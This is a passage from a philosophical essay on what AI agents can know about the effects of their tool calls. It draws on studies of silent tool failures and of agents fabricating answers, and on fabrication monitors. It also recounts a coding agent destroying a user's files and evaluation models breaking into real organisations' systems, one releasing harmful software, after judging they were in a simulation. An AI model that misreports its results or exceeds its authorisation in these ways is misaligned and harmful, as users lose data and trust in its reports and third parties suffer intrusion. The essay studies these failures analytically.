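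If the call had been a payment with the same probabilities, repeating it would be much worse. The first payment went through with probability 0.39 and the second would go through with probability 0.95, so the customer would pay twice in about 37 per cent of cases. Developers often prevent this by attaching a unique label to each request. If the server has already carried out a request with that label, it only resends its earlier reply. A tool such as "replicate" could also take a target instead of an instruction, since "make sure that ten copies exist" is safe to repeat, unlike "make ten more copies".

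A more careful exchange of messages can only do so much to avoid the problem, as computer scientists illustrate with the *Two Generals problem*. Two armies on opposite hills can win only if they attack together, and the enemy may capture any messenger who crosses the valley between them. The first general sends word to attack at dawn. She will not attack unless she knows that the message arrived, so the second general sends a confirmation. But he will not attack unless he knows that the confirmation arrived, so she has to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

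No finite exchange of messages can guarantee that they attack together. Suppose one could, and take the shortest exchange that does. The sender of the last message never finds out whether it arrived, so the sender must attack either way. The recipient must then attack even if the message doesn't arrive, or the sender might attack alone. So the exchange would have worked without the last message, which contradicts the assumption that it was the shortest.

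An agent's problem is easier than the generals' in one respect, because the server does not need confirmation that the agent received its reply. A single reply saying whether the file exists is enough if it arrives. But nothing can guarantee that it will, and the agent cannot tell from a timeout alone whether the request or the reply was lost. This matters less if the call is idempotent, because the agent can safely repeat the call in either case.

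### Failures without an error message

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's programming agent Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent went on to move the files as if the folder existed. According to Gupta's reconstruction, Windows instead renamed each file to the same name, so each one replaced the one before it and only the last survived. He concluded that an agent should read the file system after every change it makes.

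A command to create a folder does make it likely that the folder will exist, and such commands hardly ever fail, so the agent's mistake was not strictly a self-delusion. The agent might have been entitled to be quite confident, but not confident enough for what it did next, because the files were irreplaceable and listing the folder would have taken only one short call.

Researchers have studied such cases by making tools fail on purpose. In an early experiment, reported in *Tools Fail* (2024), Sun and colleagues gave models a faulty calculator. According to Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), the models often accepted wrong answers that came without an error message, though a short warning in the prompt helped. The models only had to accept or reject a single output, whereas an agent in the middle of a task has to notice the problem unprompted.

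Kraishan tested six models, from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, on 24 tasks with several steps, such as booking travel or managing files. In each trial with a fault, the software made one tool call go wrong. Three of the four kinds of fault produced an error message. In the fourth, the call worked but the reply contained a plausible wrong value, such as a number 20 to 60 per cent off or a list with an item missing. A separate model read what the agent wrote next and judged whether it had treated the reply as a problem. The agents did so in 91.3 per cent of trials with an error message, 58.8 per cent of those with a wrong value and 26.8 per cent of those where nothing was wrong.

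On these figures, an agent's complaint about a reply has a likelihood ratio of 58.8 / 26.8, or about 2.2, as evidence of a wrong value. If one reply in ten contained a wrong value, a complaint would raise the probability of a wrong value from 10 to about 20 per cent, and the absence of a complaint would lower it only to about 6 per cent. So a user should not be much reassured when an agent accepts a result without comment.

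The wrong values had little effect on the tasks' final states. The final state matched that of a run without faults in 60.4 per cent of cases, while two runs without faults matched each other in 63.3 per cent. Kraishan notes that a wrong value the agent only reads changes what it reports but not what it does. A user who had asked whether the ten copies existed could therefore still get a wrong answer.

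*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) examines agents' final answers. The researchers gave four models 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made tools fail in nine ways. Of the 2,100 runs, 17.3 per cent ended in what they call fabrication, a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent presented as fact. The rate was 5.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4, 19.0 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9 per cent for the smallest Llama model.

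The kind of fault made more difference than the model. When the tool refused permission, agents fabricated an answer in 15.3 per cent of runs and in most of the others admitted that they could not get the data. When the tool returned only part of the data without any warning, they fabricated an answer in 38.3 per cent. One agent added up the half of a sales table it received and reported a total revenue of 32,000 dollars, when the true total was 48,750. "Fabricated" is perhaps a harsh word for this, since the sum was right for the rows the agent had. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) uses the term "silent amplification" for cases where an agent treats partial output as complete evidence and so makes a small fault worse.

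To check that the content of the reply was responsible for the fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the moment of failure the same and changed only the text. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2 per cent of runs when the reply contained partial data and in 16.0 per cent when it was a plain refusal. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in only 7.0 per cent of runs, so repeated failure was not the main cause. When the data were partial or garbled, agents rarely repeated the call, apparently because they had not noticed that there was anything to retry.

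### Can instructions or reasoning help?

Telling agents to watch for bad data has helped in some tests but not in others. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut this by a factor of about ten. Kraishan added an instruction to check after every call whether the result was as expected, but the two models he tested noticed no more of the faults. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never to make up a value. Fabrication fell from 15 to 6 per cent when the tool had refused permission, but with partial data it was 40 per cent, compared with 38 per cent without the instruction.

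These findings are consistent if an instruction helps mainly when the agent already has a sign that something is missing. An agent that thinks it has all the rows can obey an instruction not to invent anything and still give the wrong total. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* also reports that the rate of dishonest answers depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply was marked as a failure.

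The evidence on reasoning is less consistent. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from reasoning in text before acting, fabrication rose in every model, and from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent overall. But when Kraishan compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary models from the same families, the reasoning models treated a smaller share of faults as problems, by 9.3 percentage points. They changed their next action more often, but did not recover more often. The results are not directly comparable, because Kaynar and colleagues removed the reasoning from the same agents while Kraishan compared different models. Kraishan's method also counts a fault as missed if the agent noticed it but did not mention it. Some reasoning may help an agent to question a reply, while training for longer reasoning may mostly help it to think of something else to try.

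Software can detect some wrong replies by checking whether they contradict other replies. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) gives the rule that the number of items that meet a condition plus the number that do not must equal the total. Suppose an agent asks how many of 50 servers hold a copy of ledger.csv, and the tool ignores the condition and returns 50. The reply is well formed and might be true. But if the tool also ignores the opposite condition, it will return 50 for the servers without a copy. The sum is then 100, so at least one of the counts is wrong.

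When a quarter of the replies were faulty, a harness with checks of this kind answered 67 per cent of the tasks, and 3.3 per cent of its answers were wrong. Without protection, the error rate was about 25 per cent. The harness reduced errors by declining to answer rather than by finding the right number. When agents were only given a warning, 70.1 per cent of answers were still wrong. Adding a short prompt that allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer reduced this to 18.2 per cent, but the same prompt had no effect on agents that had no evidence of a contradiction.

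### Perception, testimony or inference?

Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as systems that perform actions and "observe the effect of these actions". Strictly speaking, the agent in the example reads a text, which raises the question of what kind of knowledge of the disks it could get from that.

One argument that an agent can perceive what its call has done is that some replies vary with the state of the disks, much as a gauge varies with the pressure in a pipe. If there had been nine copies, a fresh listing would have shown nine. People say they can see from a gauge that the pressure is falling, and they aren't expected to justify each reading. But a listing from a stale index might vary only with the number of copies an hour ago. So even if some replies let the agent perceive an effect, it cannot tell from their wording which ones do.

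Replies also resemble testimony because they are in words, but no one vouches for this particular reply, as someone giving testimony normally would. A programmer wrote the words "copy complete" months earlier, with no opinion about ledger.csv. At most she vouched for the general claim that the program prints those words only when a copy is complete. In that respect the reply is more like the "engaged" sign on a lavatory door, which can mislead people if the bolt is broken, even though nobody has lied to them.

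The calculations with likelihood ratios treat the agent's knowledge as inference. The agent starts with a probability, considers how likely the reply would be in each case, and updates the probability. This seems the right account of how much confidence a reply can *justify*. It applies equally to gauges, signs and witnesses, and it explains why the same reply can be strong evidence from one tool and no evidence from another. But the agent needs some idea of how the tool behaves when it fails, and tool descriptions seldom include this.

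Inference is a less accurate account of what current agents do. They mostly react to an error message and otherwise take the reply as true. Kraishan compares this to *automation bias*, the tendency of human operators to accept a machine's output when nothing about its presentation suggests a fault. In the philosophy of testimony, Thomas Reid thought that people are right to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to, whereas David Hume thought they need evidence that such reports are usually true. The agents in these experiments behave as Reid recommends, but the reliability of their tools is doubtful by Hume's standard.

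### Where does checking stop?

An agent can check a reply only by making another call. If it should not trust the first reply, it seems to need a third call to check the second, and so on without end.

Adding a different kind of checker does not stop the regress. Kaynar and colleagues gave their agents a stronger model as a monitor. In an early version, the monitor judged whether a final answer was a fabrication, and of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. They then had ordinary code compare the answer with the tools' replies, and kept the model for other tasks. This reduced fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent overall, but only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent when the data were partial. An answer based on half a table can pass the comparison because it agrees with everything the agent received. The code also sometimes vetoed correct totals. The checks in *Invariant-Aware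 Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* only warn the agent for a similar reason, since software learned the rules and may have learned them wrongly.

On the probabilistic view, a reply can raise the agent's confidence before the agent has verified its source, provided that the reply is in fact more likely when the effect has occurred than when it hasn't. The agent can therefore learn from a reply without completing the regress of checks. After the timeout, one read-back raised the probability that the file existed from 0.39 to 0.98. A second read-back with the same result would raise it to 0.9998, if its errors were independent of the first one's.

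However, the independence of repeated read-backs is a strong assumption. If the first read-back was wrong because it used a stale index, the second will probably use the same index and be wrong in the same way. It is better to check in a different way, for instance by opening the file instead of listing the folder.

Even different routes may have something in common, since every reply reaches the agent through the harness. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the harness is returning replies which always show the file as present, perhaps because the whole exercise is a simulation. Then even if every tool were otherwise perfect, no number of checks after the timeout could raise the probability above

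0.388 / (0.388 + 0.001 × 0.612) ≈ 0.998.

People have this problem too, to a lesser degree. A person can check her eyesight only by relying on some sense or on someone else's word. But she can touch what she sees and ask a friend standing next to her, and these sources are less likely to fail together than several programs whose replies all pass through one harness. The agent's nearest equivalent is to ask the user to look at the disks, though the answer would also come through the harness.

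The regress ends, then, when the agent trusts something that it does not itself check. That trust may be well founded. Engineers may have tested the harness and compared the tool's listings with the actual disks, and the agent can benefit from their work without being able to repeat it. Whether the agent then knows what its call has done depends on whether gaining knowledge from a source requires knowing that the source is reliable, and philosophers disagree about that for people too.

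An agent has a reason to stop checking when another call is unlikely to change what it does next, or when the call would be more trouble than the mistake it might prevent. Gupta's agent was about to move files that it could not restore, so it should have looked for the folder first. An agent that has read a fresh listing of ten copies of ledger.csv could reasonably stop there. It could tell the user that it requested ten copies and that a later listing showed ten, and let her decide whether to look at the disks.

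## Can a dependable tool bring effects within direct knowledge?

An agent that trusts a well-tested tool without checking it treats the tool much as people treat their own hands. A typist does not inspect her fingers before typing. She knows she is typing, although nerves, muscles and keys have to work before a word appears. If she can know this directly, it seems arbitrary to say that a software agent can directly know only that it has written a call.

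In the running example, the agent had just found "replicate" in a list. Suppose instead that an agent has had long training with one tool, "save_file", which writes text to disk and almost never fails. Perhaps this agent simply saves a file, as a typist simply types a word.

### How repertoires grow

A beginner types "action" by finding the *a*, then the *c*, and so on. After enough practice, she just types the word. As Small notes, philosophers widely agree that basic actions can differ between people and change over time. Berent Enç called a person's stock of them her *repertoire*. The pianist in Kieran Setiya's example added playing C sharp to hers. Hornsby's criterion allows a repertoire to grow in this way, because practice can remove the need to know of any means of doing the action.

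The typist's repertoire already includes effects outside her body, since typing a word means getting letters onto paper or a screen. Anscombe thought this was normal, and wrote that the only description a person clearly knows of what they are doing may be of something at a distance from them. People do not start from their movements and work out what will follow. So a file's distance from the model is no reason to deny that the agent saves it directly.

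If training rewarded the agent only when the file was really on the disk, it selected calls for their contribution to saved files, much as practice selected the typist's finger movements for their contribution to words. The call would then be related to the saving as a single token is related to the call. We have also counted the sampler as part of the agent, although it is separate software, so it is fair to ask why the parser and the tool, which are more predictable, should fall outside. Occasional failures would not justify excluding the tool. People make one or two slips of the tongue per thousand words, so their speech is less dependable than a tool that fails once in ten thousand calls.

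This is a good argument that saving a file could be basic for an agent by Hornsby's criterion, and one could look for evidence that it is. Suppose developers tell a trained agent that save_file now only shows a preview and that another tool, write_file, does the saving. A typist who knows that two of her keys have been swapped will still mistype words for a while, because she doesn't consult what she knows about the keys. If the agent kept calling save_file, that would be a similar sign that it was acting from practice. If it switched at once, it was probably using the descriptions to choose its calls as means to saving the file.

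But even if saving is basic for the agent, it may not know without observation that it is saving.

### Basic, dependable and known

When a healthy person moves her hand, she does not have to do anything else in order to move it, she can depend on it to move, and she knows without observation that she is moving it. Each of these three properties can occur without the other two, but they occur together so often that it is easy to infer one from another.

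Suppose a nerve injury has left a woman with no feeling in one hand, and the hand closes on only about one in three of her attempts to clench it. When it does close, she doesn't close it by doing something else, so clenching it is a basic action. But the action isn't dependable, and she has to look to find out whether her hand has closed.

In *Easy Practical Knowledge*, Kearl and Carter describe a locksmith who is very good at picking a certain kind of lock but irrationally doubts that she can. To her surprise, the lock opens. Her success was dependable, but she achieved it by manipulating a pick and did not know she was succeeding until the lock opened.

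Suppose a man is knitting a jumper and has abandoned nine of the last ten he began. He knits it by forming stitches, so the action is not basic, and given his record he will probably never finish it. Even if he doesn't, he knows without observation that he is knitting a jumper.

A dependable tool could therefore make saving a file like the locksmith's work, in that the agent almost always succeeds but does not know it has until a result arrives. Training could also make saving a file a basic action. Concluding that the agent has direct knowledge of the save would still require a reason why skill should provide knowledge as well as success.

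### What know-how contributes

In "Practical Knowledge" (2008), Setiya argued that people know at least some of what they are intentionally doing without observation or inference, and that know-how must explain this. On his view, intending to do something involves believing that one is doing it or will do it. Someone who forms an intention therefore forms a belief before she has enough evidence for it. This is normally a bad way to form beliefs, as when a gambler decides that her horse will win. But someone who knows how to clench her fist has an ability that makes her belief true, so it is no accident that she is right.

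Setiya concluded that knowing how to do something cannot just be knowing a fact. If the woman knew only that a certain effort closes her hand, she would have to infer that her hand was closing. Her knowledge would then be the kind Sarah Paul describes, which rests on evidence about what usually works.

Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese make the stronger claim that whenever people act intentionally, they know what they are doing, and know it in virtue of knowing how to do it. Shepherd and Carter quote this claim and reject it. Setiya's man with the recovered hand is a problem for its first half, and Kirley has argued that people can be surprised when they succeed through skill. Kearl and Carter take a middle position. They think that exercising a skill gives a person some justification for believing that she is doing the thing, whether or not she believes it, and that this justification does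 not depend on watching how it goes. But doubt or a treacherous environment can prevent the belief from being knowledge. So know-how might explain direct knowledge where it exists without guaranteeing it.

Skill may also help explain Anscombe's positive claim that practical knowledge is the cause of what it understands. In *I Do What Happens*, O'Connell (2020) argues that two recent interpretations, Formalism and Normativism, fail to explain how practical knowledge can be productive while remaining non-observational. O'Connell appeals to know-how to solve this problem. This might explain what the leaves in the wind lacked, which was a skill through which their thoughts could produce their movements.

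According to Small, a person's intention settles *what* she is doing, and her know-how explains why it is no accident if she finishes. When an agent uses save_file, much of this explanation lies in the know-how of the engineers who built the tool. That cannot be decisive, since a typist did not build her keyboard either. A more important difference is what the typist and the agent can do when something starts to go wrong. Hornsby observes in *Knowledge and Abilities in Action* that someone who is able to get home from work is thereby able to keep track of where she is and stay in control on the way. Similarly, the typist often feels that she has hit the wrong key and corrects it before finishing the word. But the agent cannot steer the saving once it has written its call. If the harness waits for the tool to finish, the model is not running while the tool writes the file.

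A defender of direct knowledge could reply that skilled people often lose control before the result arrives. A champion darts player can't steer the dart after letting go, yet she hits the bullseye intentionally and by skill, while a beginner who hits it on her first throw probably lacks that skill. But the champion still watches the dart to see whether it hits. She knows without looking that she is throwing it at the bullseye. If she is confident before it lands that it will hit, her confidence seems to come from her record, which is evidence. The example therefore better supports the claim that the agent saves the file intentionally than the claim that it knows this directly.

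### Ten thousand saves

Direct knowledge of effects would also seem to make some other knowledge too easy. Kearl and Carter discuss Jonathan Vogel's (2000) case of Roxanne, who believes whatever her petrol gauge shows without knowing whether it is reliable. When it shows "full", she concludes that the tank is full. She also notes that the gauge shows this, and infers that it is right on this occasion. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is very reliable. Something has gone wrong, because she has never compared the gauge with anything else.

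An agent with direct knowledge of its saves could reason in the same way. It knows that it called save_file and, supposedly, that it saved the file, so it can infer that the tool worked. After ten thousand calls, it could conclude that the tool had worked every time, without ever checking a disk. If that conclusion is unjustified, perhaps the agent never had direct knowledge of the saves.

The difficulty is that people might be able to reason like this about their arms. A woman who has raised her arm thousands of times without looking does not seem foolish to be confident that it works. But she would normally have felt it if her arm had stayed down, so never having felt this is good evidence. Roxanne, by contrast, would have noticed nothing if her gauge had been stuck. The agent is in the woman's position if failed saves produce error messages, and in Roxanne's if they do not. How much it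 can conclude from a long uneventful history therefore depends on how the tool behaves when it fails, as well as on how often it fails.

### The cane

Someone who has used a white cane for years feels the kerb at the tip of the cane and hardly notices the handle in her palm. Michael Polanyi used this example to show how a person can come to attend *from* a tool rather than *to* it. If anything outside the body can be known directly, the cane should be.

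The user knows without observation that she is sweeping the tip of the cane to the left, and she doesn't infer this from what her wrist is doing. To that extent, what she does directly now reaches past her hand to the end of the cane. But she knows that the tip has met a kerb by perceiving it. The cane has extended her sense of touch along with her reach, and the two work together, so she would probably find out on the next sweep if the tip broke off.

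A tool call lacks this second half. The agent normally gets one reply, afterwards, and the reply may not depend on what happened. A tool would be more like a cane if it reported continuously on the state of the disk while the agent could still change what it was doing. This would also fit Schwenkler's account of practical knowledge, on which perceiving an action can help to guide it. The agent would still need observation to know the state of the disk, as the cane's user does to know about the kerb.

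### Acting without moving

A *brain-computer interface* is closer to the agent's case. Electrodes record brain activity, and a computer turns the signals into commands for a device such as a wheelchair, a robotic arm or a cursor on a screen. The user may be completely still and have to look at the screen to find out what she has done. *When Thinking is Doing* argues that we should generally treat what people do through these devices as ordinary action, and that the law should stop defining action as "willed bodily movement". Drosselmeier (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Philosophy of Mind and Action*, also treats them as a way for people to perform intentional actions, seemingly by thought alone. If this is right, an agent does not need a moving body to act.

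In many of these systems, the user moves a cursor to the right by imagining a movement of her right hand, so moving the cursor is not a basic action, though raising her arm in the ordinary way would be. With practice or a better device, she might no longer need to imagine the movement. Aflalo and colleagues (2015) recorded from a part of a paralysed person's brain that is involved in forming intentions to move. This made it possible to control a robotic arm by intending a whole action, such as picking up a bottle, without concentrating on the parts of the movement. A user of such a device might come to pick up bottles as a basic action.

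It is less clear whether she would also know that she was picking one up. Vlek and colleagues (2014) gave people a sham interface that appeared to control the gestures of a virtual hand on a display, and the participants rated their sense of control over the hand highly. Evans and colleagues (2015) used a working interface, and people's sense of agency decreased when what they saw was delayed after the relevant brain signals. In both experiments, the impression of being in control depended partly on the display, as we would expect if people were finding out what they were doing by observation. By Lam's test, it would be natural to say that they *noticed* the hand moving.

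A sense of control is not the same as knowledge, and the participants had not spent years with their devices. A more revealing test would be to switch off the display for a very experienced user and ask her where she had moved the cursor. If she were regularly right, without calculating the answer from what usually happened, her knowledge would resemble a healthy person's knowledge of where she is moving her hand in the dark. Even if she were often wrong, she might still know what she was trying to do. Hornsby allows for this in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), where she writes that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, or at least what they are trying to do, without the kind of observation that others could make.

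The design of the device also matters. Wolpaw and Wolpaw (2012) distinguish systems in which the user selects a goal, such as "drive to the bathroom", from systems in which the user controls the process, such as telling a wheelchair to turn right, then right again. Selecting a goal is easier, but the device then controls the process. Most tool calls work by selecting a goal. Automating more of the process may make a device more dependable, but the result then depends less on the user's skill. So if direct knowledge comes from skill, a more dependable tool could leave the user with less direct knowledge of the steps towards the goal.

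### Trained tools and described tools

Suppose a second agent has never used save_file and learns about it from the description "Writes the given text to the named file". The description is closer to ordinary testimony than a tool's reply, because the programmer wrote it to tell readers what the tool does. If the description is accurate, the agent can save a file at the first attempt. The agent might then count as knowing how to save a file on Katherine Hawley's account of know-how, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* summarises as successful action plus warrant, since reliable testimony is a kind of warrant.

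But know-how of this kind takes the form "I can save a file by writing this call". It depends on practicable knowledge of how to write the call, so the regress argument cannot stop there. It also seems to be knowledge of a fact about means, which Setiya thought could not support direct knowledge. Similarly, suppose a host has told a guest that the third switch works the porch light, which she cannot see from indoors. If someone asks how she knows she is turning on the light, she can only say that her host told her. The typist would neither have nor need such an answer about the word she is typing.

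After a year in the house, the guest may have forgotten that anyone told her, and may just turn on the porch light when it gets dark. So a skill can begin with testimony without continuing to depend on it. This can hardly happen to an agent whose network no longer changes and whose only information about the tool is in its context. Such an agent has to rely on that information each time it uses the tool, like a guest who has to reread her host's note every evening.

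The first agent, which learned by practice, may know things the description omits, such as how save_file behaves when the name contains a space. Kearl and Carter's account of mental rehearsal suggests another difference. In their example, Tom, who knows his way around Los Angeles, imagines his drive to the airport the night before an early flight. He works out that if his usual road is jammed, he can take two motorways and lose only a few minutes. Because he knows how to get to the airport, the rehearsal gives him knowledge of the route that he did not have to infer from anything else. An agent trained on save_file might similarly be able to work out in advance what it would do if the disk were full. The second agent could also plan, but for this tool it would have only the description to draw on.

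Practice has disadvantages too. If the developers change save_file so that it puts texts in a queue, an agent with an up-to-date description can learn this from its context, but the trained agent may go on "simply saving" and be wrong. Likewise, if an electrician had rewired the house and the host had written a new note, the guest with the note would do better than the resident. So a change may be more likely to mislead the agent that has the better claim to direct knowledge under familiar conditions.

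### "I am saving the file"

The trained agent could know directly that it was saving a file only if its training had taught it to save files. If it had practised with a simulated tool that replied "saved" whatever happened, it would have become skilled at obtaining that reply. If its training had rewarded calls only for being well formed, it would have become skilled at writing calls. In either case, its behaviour might look exactly like that of an agent that had learned to save files.

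The tool would also have to work in use as it did in training, including with large files and nearly full disks. If it worked only under favourable conditions, the agent's skill might justify its belief that the file was saved, but the belief could too easily have been false to be knowledge. For the knowledge to be direct, the belief would also have to arise from whatever made the agent write the call. An agent that read its call back and reasoned that save_file usually works might know that the file was saved, but only by inference.

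The agent would have to notice failures and change what it did next. Its knowledge could still be independent of observation. If the agent believed it was saving the file without waiting for a reply, and gave up that belief when an error arrived, the error message could play the same part as the feeling by which a healthy person notices that their arm has not moved. Anscombe's director receives no reports, so he could not notice failures. Current agents mostly assume success until they see an error, even with tools that fail silently.

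An agent that met all these conditions could say "I am saving the file" while it was still writing the call. Hornsby points out that Ann, halfway across the room to the switch, can already answer "Turning on the light" when asked what she is doing. Her answer is true although the light is still off, and she doesn't have to look at the bulb to give it. "I have saved the file" is a stronger claim, and to know it the agent would need a reply that depended on the file being there, or enough time without an error from a tool that always reports its failures.

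## Under which descriptions does an agent know what it is doing?

An agent that knows it is saving a file may not know that it is overwriting the only copy of someone's thesis. If the thesis is in the same folder and has the same name, the agent overwrites it by saving the new file.

Davidson's "Agency" illustrates this kind of ignorance with a scene from *Hamlet*. Hamlet hears a voice behind a curtain in his mother's room and runs his sword through whoever is there. He hopes it is the King, but it is the old courtier Polonius (Bradley 1905, *Shakespearean Tragedy*). When his mother asks what he has done, Hamlet answers, "Nay, I know not: Is it the king?" Davidson says that Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius, although they are the same man.

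Hamlet knows he is killing the man behind the curtain. That man is Polonius, so Hamlet is also killing Polonius, but he doesn't know it. He hopes he is killing the King, but he isn't. In most sentences, we can replace one name for a person with another and the sentence stays true. If Hamlet stabbed Polonius, and Polonius was Ophelia's father, then Hamlet stabbed Ophelia's father, whatever he believed. But after "Hamlet knew that he was" or "Hamlet intentionally", the replacement can make a true sentence false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these words create an *intensional* context, in which whether the sentence is true can depend on how we describe the action.

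Hamlet intentionally killed the man behind the curtain, but he killed Polonius unintentionally because he did not know who the man was. He could have found out by lifting the curtain first.

### One action or many?

A description of an action can also include its consequences. If someone flips a switch, and this turns on a light and alerts a burglar, she has also turned on the light and alerted the burglar. In 1965 Joel Feinberg named this the *accordion effect*, because we can stretch the description to include more of what followed or squeeze it back to the movement of a finger. Suppose the ten copies of ledger.csv fill the servers' disks, which makes another team's nightly backup fail. The agent wrote a call, made ten copies, filled the disks and stopped the backup. It may have known only that it was writing the call, and intended only to write it and make the copies. Consequences can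 continue long after an agent has finished, so nobody knows an action under every description that will ever be true of it.

Anscombe and Davidson both held that the person at the switch performs only one action. Alvin Goldman thought that she performs several, because flipping a switch and alerting a burglar are different properties, and he counted a separate action for each property. Anscombe complained that this was like taking the author of *David Copperfield* and the author of *Bleak House* for two men. Goldman's view also multiplies actions rather freely, since it implies that a man who pumps water at noon while smiling performs three actions: pumping water, pumping it at noon and pumping it while smiling.

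The one-action view has a difficulty of its own. Suppose a man poisons the people in a house by moving a pump handle:

1. His moving of his hands caused the poisoning of the people.
2. His moving of his hands was his poisoning of the people.
3. So his moving of his hands caused his moving of his hands.

The conclusion is absurd. Anscombe suggested that "caused" may also create an intensional context, in which case we cannot swap the descriptions. Davidson could also distinguish the action from its result, as he did against Danto. The word "poisoning" can refer to either, and the argument works only if it means the result in the first line and the action in the second.

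Stathopoulos worries more generally that we have no clear account of when two descriptions apply to the same event. Davidson withdrew his own first account.

Whether Davidson or Goldman is right makes little difference to what Hamlet can tell his mother. Davidson would say that Hamlet knows his action under one description but not another, whereas Goldman would say that Hamlet knows about one of his actions but not another. The dispute does affect the thesis Hunter calls Singularity, that a person is aware of each of her actions under at least one description. If Goldman is right, killing Polonius is a separate action, and Hamlet is not aware of it under any description. A defender of Singularity would then have to settle for the weaker claim that Hamlet is aware of some action *by* which he killed Polonius.

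### Deleting files tomorrow

Suppose at four on Monday an agent asks a scheduling program to delete a folder of old records at noon on Tuesday. The harness ends the agent's session at five, and the program deletes the folder on time. When did the agent delete the records?

Judith Jarvis Thomson asked the same question about people in "The Time of a Killing" (1971). In a version from Bennett's "Shooting, Killing, and Dying" (1973), A shoots B in a duel at dawn, and B dies of the wound at dusk. If the killing is the same action as the shooting, A killed B at dawn, although B lived until dusk. On this view, the agent deleted the records on Monday afternoon, although anyone could still have opened them that evening.

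One alternative is that the killing lasted from dawn to dusk. But if A had also died in the duel, he would have gone on killing B for hours after his own death. *Events, Processes, and the Time of a Killing* (2020) calls this the problem of the "acting dead". The agent would likewise have been deleting records for nineteen hours after its session ended.

Bennett answers that A performed one action, at dawn, which *became* a killing at dusk. An action can acquire new characteristics after it is over, just as a person can become famous after her death. In 1813 a woman gave birth to Richard Wagner, but nobody could have described this as giving birth to the composer of *Parsifal* until about 1880, when he composed it. Bennett adds that the law works the same way, since a charge of assault can change to homicide when the victim dies. On his account, the agent did something on Monday that became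 a deletion on Tuesday.

*Events, Processes, and the Time of a Killing* instead treats the killing as a process with an active and an inactive stage. Someone who has put a cake in the oven has finished her part, but the baking continues without her. Similarly, a queen who has poisoned a king *is killing* him while he is still alive, though she has not yet killed him. This is plausible for poison, which acts on the body until he dies. It is less plausible for the records, because nothing happens to them overnight, and there is only an entry in a list that anyone with access could cancel. Bennett's account therefore seems to fit a scheduled deletion better.

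*When Did the Killing Occur?* argues that we can say when a killing took place, but less precisely than we can for a shooting. With the records, we could learn the times of the call and of the deletion from a log, to the millisecond, and still be unsure at which of those times the agent deleted the records, so the difficulty is not a lack of precision.

On Bennett's account, an agent that says only "I have scheduled the deletion" on Monday is not ignorant of anything it has done, because "I have deleted the records" is not yet true. Once the records are deleted, the agent has deleted them intentionally, just as A killed B intentionally if A shot B in order to kill him.

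But suppose someone saves her photographs in the folder on Monday night, after the agent has asked the program to delete everything in it. The program then deletes the photographs too. The agent intentionally deleted everything in the folder, which included the photographs, but it did not intentionally delete the photographs. Unlike Hamlet, who could have lifted the curtain before he struck, the agent could not have discovered the photographs by looking, because they were not in the folder on Monday afternoon.

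### Knowing the text but not the target

An agent can also be wrong about the existing state of the system it is acting on. Suppose it calls a tool to delete the folder "old_reports" on the machine "test". Last week an engineer changed a settings file, so "test" now refers to the machine that serves the company's customers. The agent knows every word of its call, but rereading it would not reveal the mistake.

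The agent knows that it is deleting a folder on whichever machine "test" refers to, but it does not know that it is deleting the customers' reports. It could probably have found out by checking what the machine was for, or by listing the folder and noticing the customers' names. That matters for whether we blame the agent or its developers, but the agent still deleted the reports unintentionally.

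### Real companies in a fictional exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises. Anthropic found the incidents, which involved six runs and three models, by reviewing 141,006 test runs.

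In July, Anthropic said that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because of what they had been told. After investigating the incidents more thoroughly and reporting a fourth, from January 2026, it said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed. The first three incidents differ in which description of its action the model lacked.

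Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In its reasoning, it recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Researchers later replayed the record of one run, stopping at various points to question the model. In 89 per cent of its answers it said that the company was real, and in 75 per cent it said that it was authorised to access the system. But when they asked who had authorised it, and whether the authorisation covered a real company's system, it always conceded that it had no permission.

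So Opus 4.7 seems to have known that it was breaking into a real company's system, but not that it lacked permission. More evidence that the company was real could not have established this. When the researchers added a record showing that the business was years old, the model still accessed the system in 67 per cent of replays, compared with 69 per cent without the record. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced this to 23 per cent, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's permission depended on what people had agreed, which it could have found out by asking them.

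Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, it had reasoned that if this were the real internet, the release would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run individually to separate copies of the model, and the copies took 79 per cent of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly taken the evidence as a sign of a real system for only about 1 per cent of its actions.

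Anthropic regards this difference as evidence of biased reasoning. Some of the difference may have been reasonable, because the copies saw each piece without the instructions, whereas the model in the exercise had been told there was no internet access. Suppose such a statement is true 99 times out of 100, so the odds of being on the real internet start at 1 to 99. Suppose also that each sign of reality is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the signs are independent, two of them make the odds about even, and a third makes them about ten to one. The false statement could therefore justify discounting the first sign or two, but not a long series.

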